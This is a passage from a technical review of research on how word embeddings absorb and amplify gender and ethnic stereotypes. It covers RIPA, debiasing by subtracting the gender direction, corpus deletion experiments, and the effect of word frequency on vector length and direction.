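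λ |x − y|² = α − PMI(x, y) − log P(x, y)

Here α depends on how often words turn up in their own contexts, and the researchers treated it as the same for every pair. Dividing the log ratio by λ and by the distance gives

RIPA(w) = log [ P(w | x) / P(w | y) ] / √( λ (α − PMI(x, y) − log P(x, y)) )

The denominator depends only on x and y, so for a given pair the predicted RIPA is the log ratio multiplied by a constant. In the invented corpus from the first section, "nurse" is four times as likely to appear near "she" as near "he", so with "he" as x the log ratio is −1.39. If λ is 1 and the distance between the vectors for "he" and "she" is 3, the predicted RIPA is −0.46. If "nurse" scored −0.92 in the trained embedding, training would have doubled the association.

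### The Wikipedia experiment

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained an SGNS embedding on Wikipedia and calculated both values for each word with ten pairs of group words, from "woman" and "man" to "Mary" and "John". They averaged over the pairs and compared the sizes of the two averages, ignoring their signs. The comparison covered 164 words that are gendered by definition, 68 stereotyped words, and 200 neutral words, which they drew at random from those that occur at least 10,000 times. Negative values are female:

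| | In the corpus | In the embedding | Change in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gender-specific words, average size** | 0.231 | 0.522 | +0.291 |
| queen | −0.365 | −0.826 | +0.462 |
| king | 0.058 | 0.200 | +0.142 |
| **Stereotyped words, average size** | 0.253 | 0.450 | +0.197 |
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 | +0.858 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 | +0.795 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 | −0.077 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 | +0.099 |
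| **Neutral words, average size** | 0.125 | 0.119 | −0.006 |
| ballpark | 0.254 | 0.050 | −0.204 |
| hormonal | −0.326 | −0.551 | +0.225 |

The increases for gender-specific and stereotyped words were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the change for neutral words was not (p = 0.84). Individual neutral words such as "ballpark" and "hormonal" did shift, but the shifts cancelled out. Ethayarajh and colleagues attributed these shifts to chance errors in fitting the matrix.

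Training moved all four stereotyped words in the table towards their stereotype, though comparing only the sizes of the associations partly hides this. "Doctor" leaned slightly female in the text, so its association shrank as training moved it towards the male side. "Architect" moved in the same direction, from leaning female to leaning male. The paper prints only these four examples, so the other 64 may not all behave this way.

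Converting the values for "nurse" back into ratios shows roughly how large the effect is. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* gives an average for PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y) of −11.2 over family pairs in Wikipedia. With Ethayarajh and colleagues' constants, the denominator in the RIPA formula is then about 3.2. On that basis, "nurse" is about 1.8 times as likely to appear near the female words as near the male ones, but its vector is positioned as if the ratio were about 28.

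The researchers' explanation is second-order association. The prediction uses only direct co-occurrences with the group words, but "king" and "man" also share many other contexts. Because the embedding only approximates the matrix, words with shared contexts can end up closer than their direct co-occurrences justify. The researchers did not test this separately, but it fits the finding by Korchinski and colleagues that analogies still work after the direct co-occurrences between their words are removed. It could also explain the result for "doctor". If writers mention that a doctor is a woman more often than that a doctor is a man, the direct counts will lean female even though the word's other contexts resemble those of words for men.

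### The two constants

The comparison assumes that word vectors and context vectors are proportional. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, which supplies this assumption, calls its conditions idealised. If λ is positive, a word's dot product with its own context vector can never be negative, a problem that word2vec's separate context vectors are meant to avoid. Mimno and Thompson (2017) also found that SGNS word vectors and context vectors point in roughly opposite directions. Some of this does not affect RIPA, because it uses only differences such as "man" minus "woman", and anything that all the vectors have in common cancels out.

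The formula for distance fits real vectors only moderately well. Across random pairs of words in Wikipedia, the predicted and actual squared distances had a correlation of 0.50, so the prediction explained about a quarter of the variation.

Ethayarajh and colleagues set λ to 1, the value they expected in practice, and α to −1, because that value brought the predicted distances between their group words closest to the actual ones. They noted that the true α might differ. Taken literally, an α of −1 would mean that "woman" has about a 60% chance of appearing in its own context, which is far too high. It is better to treat α as a correction that fits the predicted distances to the actual ones.

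A wrong constant would multiply all the corpus values by roughly the same factor. No single factor would remove the differences between groups, because embedding values are 2.3 times the corpus values for gender-specific words, 1.8 times for stereotyped words and 0.95 times for neutral words. If the corpus values were all 1.8 times as large, stereotyped words would show no strengthening on average, but neutral words would have lost almost half their association in training. The experiment is therefore better evidence that gendered words gained relative to neutral words than that they gained in absolute terms.

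RIPA also depends on the lengths of the vectors, so values from different embeddings are not comparable. James and Alvarez-Melis (2019), in *Probabilistic Bias Mitigation in Word Embeddings*, reported an average of 2.895 for a list of mostly neutral words in a fastText embedding, well above any value in the table. Removing the gender direction cut that average to 0.096 but left the words' neighbours as stereotyped as before, so RIPA does not capture much of the stereotyping found in a word's nearest neighbours.

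### The choice of words

Part of the contrast between the groups could come from how Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the words, a possibility they do not discuss. They took the gender-specific and stereotyped words from the analogies of Bolukbasi and colleagues, whose program had searched an embedding for pairs that differ in the way "she" differs from "he". Such a search, which was not used to choose the neutral words, favours words whose vectors exaggerate the gender association in the text over words for which training weakened it.

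Using two corpora limits this problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched an embedding of Google News, and chance associations in that embedding should not recur in one trained on Wikipedia. But if SGNS tends to exaggerate the associations of certain words in any corpus, those words would be overrepresented on the list. The increase of 0.197 is therefore an estimate for words already known for their stereotyped vectors, and the average increase for all occupations could be smaller. A fairer test would calculate both values for occupations from an official list.

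### Counts and vectors on the same occupations

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, did use an official list of occupations, although they compared rankings and not sizes. They calculated the log ratio of P(w | x) to P(w | y) straight from the counts in Wikipedia, with eight female words pooled as x and eight male words as y. They then correlated it with the percentage of women in each job in the United States, and did the same for two embeddings of the same text. Counts did about as well as vectors:

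| | Counts | SGNS | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| First names used by both sexes | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A correlation doesn't change when every association doubles, so these figures don't rule out that training strengthens the associations. But they do suggest that training adds little information about which jobs women hold. Caliskan and colleagues had found much weaker results with simple co-occurrence, perhaps because, unlike PMI, it doesn't correct for word frequency.

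In this corpus "nurse" was 3.7 times as likely to appear near the female words as near the male ones, about twice the rough estimate of 1.8 above. The two calculations used different word lists, and one pooled the words while the other averaged over pairs. Even a ratio of 3.7 would predict a RIPA of only about −0.41, less than half the size of the −1.047 in the embedding.

Counts also come with a margin of error. If w occurs n₁ times near the female words and n₂ times near the male ones, and both numbers are small compared with the total, the 95% interval for the log ratio is

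log ratio ± 1.96 · √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With 40 occurrences each, as in the invented corpus, a ratio of 4 has an interval from 2.6 to 6.2. Using this test, Valentini and colleagues found that most occupations differed significantly from zero. When they ran a permutation test on the SGNS scores by shuffling the eight female and eight male words, only two occupations were significant. They concluded that permutation tests need long word lists. The interval also measures uncertainty from chance in the counts, whereas the permutation test measures uncertainty from the choice of group words. The interval is probably too narrow because it treats every co-occurrence as independent, even though a single article about a nurse can contain dozens of them.

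Some evidence suggests that direct co-occurrence matches job statistics better than vector similarity does. In *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018) used the trained word and context vectors of SGNS to estimate how strongly each occupation co-occurs with female and male words. Across 96 occupations, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.67 with women's share of the job, compared with 0.59 for average cosine similarity and 0.58 for a measure like RIPA. In a smaller set of 40 occupations, the corresponding figures were 0.66, 0.55 and 0.50. With GloVe, the co-occurrence estimate had no consistent advantage, and cosine similarity did slightly better in the smaller set (0.60 against 0.56).

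The team looked for the contexts that contributed most to each cosine similarity score. Those that moved "physician" towards the female side included "midwife", "nurse" and "nursing". Physicians and women are both mentioned near those words, but that is little evidence of whether the physicians are women. Shared contexts can therefore obscure an association as well as strengthen it.

Rekabsaz and colleagues also found that "nurse" and "housekeeper" were more female by the direct estimate than by cosine similarity, which seems to contradict the Wikipedia experiment. But they rescaled each measure using its lowest and highest values over all words, so their result describes how a word compares with other words. Their direct estimate also came from trained vectors, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues used counts.

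They then added a copy of every sentence to the corpus with the gendered words swapped, so that "she" became "he" and "father" became "mother". They tracked ten occupations that had leaned clearly towards one gender. After retraining, all ten fell within the range the team counted as unbiased on both measures. At least for these words, training seems to produce a clear gender lean only when the text has some imbalance.

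### A century of occupations and stereotypes

If embeddings reflect texts, and texts reflect society, the associations in embeddings should change as society does. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues tested this for the United States in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (2018). They measured how much closer each occupation was to words for women than to words for men, using ordinary distance between vectors instead of cosines. In the Google News embedding, women's share of each occupation in 2015 accounted for about half the variation in this score (r² = 0.499), and occupations split evenly between women and men scored close to zero.

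For earlier periods, the team used nine embeddings of historical American texts, one for each decade from 1910 to 1990. The scores tracked the share of women in each occupation less closely, with an r² as low as 0.12 in some decades, but the relationship was stable. A single formula for the whole century had an r² of 0.24, and adding a separate term for each decade raised this only to 0.30. A given score therefore corresponded to roughly the same share of women in any decade. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average occupation moved closer to the female words as women entered these jobs. Throughout the century, though, occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to the male words.

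The embedding matched people's stereotypes better than it matched the census. For occupations with both kinds of data, the embedding had an r² of 0.66 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female a job is, and 0.45 with women's actual share of the job. Where the embedding differed from the census, the ratings tended to differ in the same direction (a correlation of 0.81). This could be because writers describe jobs in stereotyped ways or because training strengthens the stereotype. Garg and colleagues did not measure co-occurrences in the text, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

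Ethnic associations followed the census less closely, with an r² of 0.28 for Hispanic surnames and 0.07 for Asian ones. The adjectives closest to Asian surnames, compared with White ones, included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel" in 1910 but "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive" in 1990. Surveys of Princeton students provide a rough check. Changes between 1933 and 1969 in the traits that students ascribed to Chinese people correlated with changes in the embeddings, with an r² of 0.47. The method did not work for Black Americans, because many of their surnames are also common among White Americans.

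### Gender gaps across states and countries

Another way to separate the effects of text and training is to train many embeddings by the same method on text from different places. Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues did this in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2019; posted online again in January 2026 with the same results), using English tweets from 2018 that covered 99 countries, the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. For each place, they averaged the vectors of the female words and of the male words, then measured how far sets of other words extended along the line between the two averages. This is the RIPA calculation with averages in place of single group words.

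Words about government leaned more female in countries where women had more political power (R² = 0.28). In the United States, words about threats leaned more female in states where women earned less relative to men (R² = 0.51). For randomly chosen sets of words, R² never exceeded 0.09. Because the method was the same everywhere, a uniform strengthening of associations in training can't explain why places differ.

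Some of these figures are probably too high. Friedman and colleagues used a fifth of the places to choose which words to keep in each set, then calculated R² over all the places, including that fifth. They also compared many sets of words with many statistics. English tweets are a poor sample of most countries, and the researchers state that their correlations do not show causation.

The training method still affected the strength of the link between threat words and the pay gap. With the words chosen using all the states, the R² was 0.61 for skip-gram word2vec, 0.38 for fastText and 0.30 for GloVe, all trained on the same tweets.

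A strong association in an embedding is not a reliable sign of a large gender gap in the society that produced the text. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* (2023) applied WEAT-based scores to fastText embeddings trained on Wikipedia in 82 languages and on web text in 75. The scores covered career and family, maths and liberal arts, and science and arts. The stereotypes were stronger in richer countries, although many of those countries have relatively small gender gaps in education and politics.

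## Why do stereotyped neighbours remain when the direct evidence is removed?

Stereotyped neighbours remain because the association between a word like "nurse" and women comes from many contexts, including ones that never mention gender. Researchers found this by subtracting gender from trained vectors, or by deleting or rewriting sentences before training. These changes usually weakened direct links to words like "she", but stereotyped words mostly stayed close to one another.

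### Subtracting the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed the best-known method of removing bias from an embedding, which researchers call debiasing. It uses the gender direction g, scaled to length 1. The method subtracts each gender-neutral word's component along g and rescales the result to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w·g) g) / |w − (w·g) g|

The new vector is at a right angle to g, so it leans towards neither gender. Words such as "queen" should keep their gender, so the team identified 218 gender-specific words from dictionary definitions and trained a classifier to find the rest. This gave 6,449 gender-specific words among the embedding's 3 million words and phrases. A final step makes the vectors of pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" differ only in gender, so that "babysit" is equally close to both.

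The method did well in the team's own tests. Crowd workers judged the top 150 she–he analogies, and the share that at least half of them called stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. The answer to "He is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard benchmarks of embedding quality changed by at most 0.4 points.

The stable benchmarks reflect how little the subtraction changes. Across 327 occupations, the average cosine with g, ignoring signs, was 0.08. A word with that cosine loses only 0.08², or 0.6%, of its squared length. An invented example shows what can remain:

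| | Gender direction | Care (+) or machines (−) | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| nanny | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| mechanic | −1 | −2 | 2 |

Setting the first column to zero makes all three words neutral. Yet the cosine between "nurse" and "nanny" stays at 0.95, and the cosine between "nurse" and "mechanic" only rises from −0.11 to 0. The second column still separates the words by their original gender association.

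Bolukbasi and colleagues were aware of this problem, which they called indirect bias. In their embedding "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", perhaps because both "receptionist" and "softball" have female associations. They measured how much of a similarity comes from gender by comparing the cosine before and after the subtraction:

β = (cosine before − cosine after) / cosine before

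For "receptionist" and "softball", β was 67%. After debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations furthest towards "softball", but "bookkeeper" dropped only from second place to fourth. The team found these changes promising but had no independent measure of how much indirect bias there should be.

### What the subtraction guarantees

Ethayarajh and colleagues later proved that, under certain conditions, the subtraction is equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus. They define "unbiased" narrowly. Let M be the matrix of word–context associations that the embedding factorises, and let S be a list of word pairs, such as "man" and "woman". A word w is unbiased with respect to S if M(w, x) = M(w, y) for every pair (x, y) in S. For SGNS, this means that w makes up the same share of the contexts of "man" as of "woman".

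The proof takes one line. With x_c and y_c as the context vectors of x and y,

M(w, x) − M(w, y) = w·(x_c − y_c) = λ w·(x − y)

The first equality holds if the vectors reproduce the matrix without error. The second holds if context vectors are proportional to word vectors, as assumed in the previous section. Subtracting w's component along x − y makes the right-hand side zero, so the two cells become equal.

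With several pairs, one has to remove the whole space that their differences span, which can have as many dimensions as there are pairs. The vectors must also keep their original lengths, because vectors rescaled to length 1 may no longer reproduce the matrix. Bolukbasi and colleagues rescaled their vectors to length 1 and removed only one direction, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to their embedding.

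Even when every condition holds, the guarantee covers only the pairs on the list. A word unbiased with respect to "man" and "woman" may still be biased with respect to "policeman" and "policewoman".

### The neighbours after debiasing

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested how much gender information remains after debiasing in two embeddings: Bolukbasi and colleagues' debiased Google News embedding and a version of GloVe called GN-GloVe. GN-GloVe's training concentrates gender information in the last number of each vector, which users can then drop. Gonen and Goldberg excluded words that are gendered by definition and classed the rest as male or female by where they lay between "he" and "she" before debiasing.

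Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words most strongly associated with men and the 500 most strongly associated with women before debiasing, and had a program sort them into two clusters using only their debiased vectors. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and had it predict which gender 4,000 others were associated with before debiasing, where guessing would score 50%. Finally, they counted the male-associated words among each word's nearest neighbours and correlated that count with the word's original bias.

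| | Google News, before | Google News, after | GloVe, standard | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match former gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Neighbours and original bias, all words (correlation) | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbours and original bias, occupations (correlation) | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

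"Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it can still have neighbours such as "receptionist" and "caregiver". When Gonen and Goldberg ran WEAT with male and female first names, the links to career and family, maths and arts, and science and arts also remained statistically significant, although the last was borderline in the Google News embedding (p = 0.047).

Other debiasing methods also left gender information in the embeddings. *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2021) compared six of them on a GloVe embedding of Wikipedia. Bolukbasi and colleagues' method cut the average projection on the gender direction from 0.0375 to 0.0007, yet the clusters still matched the words' original gender associations 80.5% of the time and the classifier was right 90.7% of the time. One of Ding and colleagues' own methods had the lowest figures, 79.1% and 85.5%.

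These percentages probably overstate how much stereotype remains. The most female words in the Google News embedding included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male included "rookie" and "training camp". A program could separate many such words by topic without any information about gender. George, Chew and Needell (2023) pointed out in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* that a word's ordinary meaning can partly predict its stereotype, so it is unclear how dispersed stereotyped words ought to be. The occupation result is less open to this objection because all the words belong to one broad topic. It also shows the largest drop in correlation for the Google News embedding, though much of the correlation remains.

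The theorem and these findings are compatible because they concern different cells of the matrix. Under the theorem, the cells that link "nurse" to the listed words, such as "she" and "he", become equal. Gonen and Goldberg compared neutral words with each other, whose similarity depends on thousands of other cells. The subtraction changes a cell such as the one for "nurse" and "patient" only by the small part that comes from gender, so "nurse" and "caregiver" still have nearly the same rows as each other and therefore similar vectors. A corpus that met the theorem's definition could mention nurses equally often with each pronoun, relative to chance, and still describe nurses and caregivers in the same words.

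### Deleting word pairs from the text

Subtraction does not show whether the direct evidence was needed during training. In *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) tested this for analogies by deleting sentences and retraining. They used 80% of a web corpus of 132 million sentences and trained the version of word2vec that predicts a word from its context.

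The researchers made four edited corpora for each relation, such as male–female. The milder deletion removed every sentence that contained both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen". The harsher deletion removed every sentence that contained any two words from the relation's vocabulary, such as "queen" and "woman". Because deletion also makes the words rarer, the researchers repeated both versions with replacements. For each deleted sentence, they added two from the unused part of the corpus, each containing one of the two words.

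Two of the question sets concern gender. One has 506 questions about family words and royalty, and the other has 2,450 questions about male–female pairs. The last column averages all six relations in the benchmark that contains the family questions:

| Corpus | Family | Male–female | Six relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.1% | 48.0% | 51.9% |
| Pairs deleted | 85.0% | 42.8% | 43.7% |
| Pairs deleted, sentences replaced | 82.0% | 43.5% | 43.9% |
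| Any two words deleted | 69.8% | 38.6% | 41.2% |
| Any two words deleted, sentences replaced | 72.9% | 40.0% | 42.7% |

The harsher deletion is more relevant to stereotypes because removing sentences that contain both "queen" and "woman" is like removing those that contain both "nurse" and "she". Removing sentences that contain both "queen" and "king" has no such parallel. For the family questions, the harsher deletion removed 2.8 million sentences, but with replacement sentences the embedding kept four-fifths of its original accuracy. The right answer was still among the ten nearest words 89.7% of the time.

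Direct co-occurrence did contribute somewhat to accuracy. The milder deletion lowered accuracy by the most percentage points for the capitals of the world, from 49.4% to 31.3%. Among the family questions, accuracy tended to fall somewhat more when the two words in a pair had appeared together in a larger share of their total appearances (a correlation of 0.315).

Analogy scores are also an imperfect measure of what remains after the edit. The search excludes the three words in the question, so it can return "queen" just because "queen" is close to "king", even if the gender direction has become less accurate. But that closeness must still come from contexts the two words share, because no sentence in the edited corpora contains both.

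Korchinski and colleagues explained the result in 2025 with their attribute model. In this model, d attributes give 2^d words, and each word has exactly one partner that differs from it only in gender. Deleting these pairs therefore changes one cell in each row. With eight attributes, that is 256 of 65,536 cells.

How much the vectors change when the direct evidence is removed depends on the size of the change to the matrix relative to the strength of its leading eigenvectors, the strongest patterns in it. With d attributes, the strength of these patterns grows like 2^d, while the change grows at most like √(2^d). When d is 8, 2^d is 256 and √(2^d) is 16. The change cannot alter the strength of any pattern by more than its own size, so the leading patterns, which give the embedding its dimensions, survive.

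The team checked this on Wikipedia by resetting the cells for matching pairs as if the two words co-occurred no more often than chance predicts. Accuracy barely fell, even when they did this for every family of analogies at once. In their simulations, though, the deletion added weak, noisy patterns that spoiled the analogies in embeddings with very many dimensions.

This calculation covers only the milder deletion. The harsher deletion changes up to 45 cells in each of the 46 family words' rows. That is still a small part of each row when the vocabulary is large, but these cells hold much of the direct information about gender, which may be why accuracy fell further.

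### Stereotypes linked through a third word

George and colleagues studied associations between words that are stereotyped but not gendered by definition, such as "handsome" and "engineer". They called these associations indirect stereotypes. If writers mostly use both words for men, the two will co-occur more often than they otherwise would, even if nobody thinks engineers are especially handsome.

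In one example, "engineer" refers to a man twice as often as to a woman, and writers call male engineers handsome three times as often as female ones. If writers call female engineers handsome at rate p, the overall rate is ⅔ × 3p + ⅓ × p = 7p/3. With equal numbers of men and women, it would be ½ × 3p + ½ × p = 2p. The gender imbalance raises the rate by a sixth. This excess also appears in sentences without a pronoun, because the engineer in them is still more likely to be a man.

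The researchers designed a method to remove this excess from the co-occurrence counts before training. It labels each word–context pair as masculine, feminine or neither, according to the words around it. These surrounding words get their scores from how often they appear near eight masculine words, such as "he" and "men", and eight feminine ones. If s is the label, the probability that a and b co-occur is

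P(a, b) = Σ P(a | b, s) · P(s | b) · P(b)

where the sum runs over the three labels. The method replaces P(s | b), the mix of labels around b, with P(s), the mix in the whole corpus. "Engineer" then has the same proportion of masculine contexts as an average word.

For comparison, George and colleagues used a method that swaps gendered words in the text. *It's All in the Name* (2019) extended such swaps to first names, pairing the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender in US records. It matched names by how common they are and how specific they are to one gender. Frequency matters because a rare female name swapped with a common male one would then appear almost entirely in masculine contexts, where it could link masculine words just as the old name did.

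The team trained GloVe ten times with each method and ran WEAT. Their indirect tests contained no gendered words or names. They compared stereotypically masculine adjectives, such as "tough" and "handsome", and feminine ones, such as "fussy" and "sentimental", with occupations and school subjects. The table gives median effect sizes:

| | Original | Swapped words | Adjusted counts |
|---|---|---|---|
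| **Direct tests** | | | |
| Maths and arts, gendered words | 0.90 | −0.73 | 0.20 |
| Science and arts, gendered words | 0.89 | −0.62 | 0.24 |
| Career and home, first names | 1.77 | 1.60 | 1.71 |
| **Indirect tests** | | | |
| Occupations, adjectives | 1.14 | 1.03 | 0.81 |
| Maths and arts, adjectives | 1.31 | 1.38 | 1.14 |
| Science and arts, adjectives | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.15 |

Swapping reversed two of the direct associations but hardly affected the indirect ones. This is because changing "he is a handsome engineer" to "she is a handsome engineer" still leaves "handsome" next to "engineer". The earlier swapping experiment by Rekabsaz and colleagues could not have detected indirect stereotypes, because both of their measures compared occupations with gendered words.

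Adjusting the counts lowered all three indirect scores only modestly, and the ranges over the ten training runs overlapped with the original ranges. Zero may also be the wrong target because, as George and colleagues noted, "carpenter" could be closer to "strong" than to "emotional" for reasons unrelated to gender.

To control the source of the association, they added 32,000 artificial sentences to 3 million real ones. Each had the form "she is a [adjective] [noun]" or "he is a [adjective] [noun]", using 20 invented adjectives and 20 invented nouns, half of each feminine and half masculine. Each pair of a feminine adjective and a feminine noun appeared 90 times with "she" and 10 times with "he", with the counts reversed for masculine pairs. Each mixed pair appeared 30 times with each pronoun.

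Nouns and adjectives of the same gender therefore co-occurred 100 times and mixed pairs 60 times, but only because of gender. A feminine noun had a feminine adjective in 75% of its sentences with "she" and 25% of those with "he". Giving both pronouns equal weight makes the average 50%, which is no preference. In unmodified GloVe, the effect size between the adjectives and nouns was 2.00, the maximum. Adjusting the counts reduced it to 1.41, while the effect sizes with gendered words fell from 2.00 to 0.91 for adjectives and 0.83 for nouns. Effect sizes depend on the spread of the scores, so these figures do not show what fraction of each association remained, but the association between adjectives and nouns was clearly harder to remove.

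### Changing the neighbours themselves

Stereotyped neighbours can be removed, at least in part. James and Alvarez-Melis adjusted the vectors of a fastText embedding so that a word would be equally probable given its male-stereotyped and its female-stereotyped neighbours. They scored the imbalance among each word's neighbours, where zero means no imbalance. Subtracting the gender direction had barely changed this score, but their adjustment reduced it from 0.323 to 0.083, or to 0.034 when they also balanced the probabilities for pairs such as "he" and "she". However, the adjustment targeted the same kind of neighbours that the score counts, so other traces of gender may have survived.

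These experiments suggest that an association in an embedding need not depend on any single piece of evidence. Shared contexts can keep "nurse" near other female-stereotyped words even after its link to "she" is removed. It is less clear how much of the link to "she" shared contexts could produce on their own, because none of these researchers deleted every sentence that mentions nurses alongside gendered words and then retrained the embedding. Chiang and colleagues ran the closest experiment, but they used words such as "queen", whose many other contexts may reveal gender more clearly than those of "nurse" do.

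## How does a word's frequency enter its vector?

Frequency enters a word's vector mainly through training, which places common words near one another even when they have nothing else in common. This is surprising because SGNS and GloVe fit quantities closely related to PMI, which divides frequency out. Researchers have reported traces of frequency in embeddings since 2015. The clearest evidence comes from *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022), in which Valentini, Sosa and colleagues trained embeddings on a copy of Wikipedia with its words in random order and found that the similarity of two words still depended on how common they were.

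### Why frequency should cancel out

In the invented corpus from the first section, "nurse" occurs in 500 word-context pairs, 40 of them with "she", compared with 5 expected by chance. Suppose "nurse" becomes twice as common but keeps the same mix of contexts. It then occurs 80 times with "she", compared with 10 expected by chance, so the ratio is still 8 and the PMI is unchanged. The same is true of every cell in the row for "nurse", so an embedding that reproduced the PMI matrix exactly could keep the same vector for the word.

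Real training differs from this ideal. The SGNS target of PMI minus log k assumes that random contexts follow plain word frequency, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes. With word2vec's power of 3/4, the best dot product is instead

w·c = PMI(w, c) − log k + ¼ log P(c) + a constant

A context 100 times as common as another therefore gets an extra 1.15 with every word. Because this bonus is the same for every w, it doesn't separate common words from rare ones, but it gives all the word vectors something in common.

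SGNS gives frequent pairs more weight (*Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings*, 2024), so a word's own frequency affects its vector when the fit is imperfect. According to *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026), GloVe's objective leaves its bias terms undetermined, so some of the frequency may end up in the vectors instead.

### Vector length

The first effect of frequency that researchers studied closely was on the length of a word's vector. Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, varied a word's frequency while keeping its contexts roughly the same. They replaced each occurrence of a word such as "squad" in Wikipedia with one of several invented words, choosing the first about half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and so on. They then trained the version of word2vec that predicts a word from its context.

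In each such family, the more common invented words had longer vectors. Length also depended on context. When Wilson and Schakel kept a word's frequency constant but scattered some of its occurrences at random through the corpus, its vector became shorter. A long vector can therefore mean that a word is common or that its contexts are distinctive.

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, gave a theoretical reason for the link between length and frequency. In their model, a "discourse vector" c represents the current topic and drifts slowly as the text goes on. The probability of each word is proportional to e^(c·v), where v is the word's vector. If topics are equally likely to point in any direction, a long vector has larger positive and larger negative dot products with them than a short one. The exponential rewards the positive values more than it penalises the negative ones. Dot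 products of 1 and −1 give an average of 1.54, for example, while 2 and −2 give 3.76. Words with longer vectors are therefore more common overall:

log P(w) ≈ |v|² / 2d − log Z

Here d is the number of dimensions and Z is a constant. The model also implies that the PMI of two words is approximately their dot product divided by d. An embedding can therefore fit PMI with its dot products and still contain frequency in the lengths of its vectors.

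In the embedding that Arora and colleagues designed to fit this model, squared vector length had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of word frequency. The correlation was much weaker in word2vec and GloVe, possibly because those methods have more free parameters. The pattern also doesn't hold in every language model. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports that, early in the training of the language model OLMo-1B, the length of its output vectors increases with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then decreases. *Lost in Interpolation* (2026) found almost no relationship between length and frequency in a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several steps.

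Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so length alone can't explain why common words would be near one another. If the model of Arora and colleagues held exactly, two common words would have a lower cosine than two rare words with the same positive PMI, because the same dot product would be divided by greater lengths. Frequency can affect a word's nearest neighbours only by changing the direction of the vectors.

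### Vector direction

Wilson and Schakel found that a word's frequency affects its vector. In a family of invented words that all had the same contexts, the cosine between the most common word and the others fell steadily as the others became rarer. Another group had reported in 2015 that a simple classifier could identify very rare words from the direction of their vectors alone. They argued that the vectors encode frequency itself, not just differences in meaning between common and rare words. The results for the invented words support this, because words in the same family did not differ in meaning.

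Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, averaged all the vectors in each of the six English embeddings they tested. The average was far from zero, with a length between about a sixth and a half of a typical vector's. They subtracted it and calculated the principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. The first two were visibly related to word frequency. Removing the average and the first two or three components brought cosines closer to human judgements of similarity in 13 of 14 comparisons. The largest gain was on a benchmark of rare words, where GloVe's score rose from 46.4 to 52.0. We would expect this if frequency had distorted the similarities of rare words most, though the components could also contain other information.

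In *FRAGE*, Gong, He and colleagues (2018) called the most frequent 20% of the vocabulary popular and the other 80% rare. Over 90% of the nearest neighbours of rare words were also rare, compared with the 80% expected by chance. The neighbours' meanings are better evidence that frequency affects a word's position. In a word2vec embedding of Google News, the words nearest to "Peking" included "quickest", "multicellular" and "epigenetic", while "Beijing" and "China" were far away. Popular words had neighbours with related meanings.

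Gong and colleagues suggested that popular and rare words get different vectors because training adjusts the vectors of popular words more often. All vectors start near the origin, and those adjusted more often end up farther from it. The researchers found that the vectors of popular words moved twice as far on average as those of rare words. This supports their explanation, but distance from the origin is a vector's length, and they don't explain why the directions should differ.

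### The narrow cone

In *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, Mimno and Thompson found that SGNS word vectors form a narrow cone, with the context vectors on the opposite side. The random pairs are one reason the word vectors share a direction. At the start of training, all dot products are close to zero, so the model gives every pair a probability of about 0.5 of being real. Each real pair therefore pulls a word vector towards a context vector about as hard as each random pair pushes it away. With five random pairs for every real one, the pushes outweigh the pulls by five to one, and the two sets of vectors move apart. When Mimno and Thompson increased the number of random pairs per real pair from 1 to 15, the word vectors lined up more strongly with their average.

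A cone makes the vectors of unrelated words similar, but it doesn't by itself make common words more similar to each other than rare ones are. In SGNS, Mimno and Thompson found that a word's frequency had little effect on its dot product with the average vector, although the rarest words had slightly lower values. GloVe vectors did not form such a cone, but frequency clearly affected them, and the common words formed a cluster that pointed away from the rare words.

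Mimno and Thompson got these results from a small sample of Wikipedia, using vectors of only 50 numbers. They also compared words mainly with an average vector, which could hide differences between particular pairs of words.

### The shuffled Wikipedia

To compare words directly, Valentini and colleagues trained SGNS, GloVe and fastText on the English Wikipedia of April 2021, which came to 1.2 billion words after cleaning. They grouped the vocabulary by frequency, from words that occur about 100 times to words that occur millions of times. For each pair of groups, they drew 500 random word pairs and averaged their cosine similarities.

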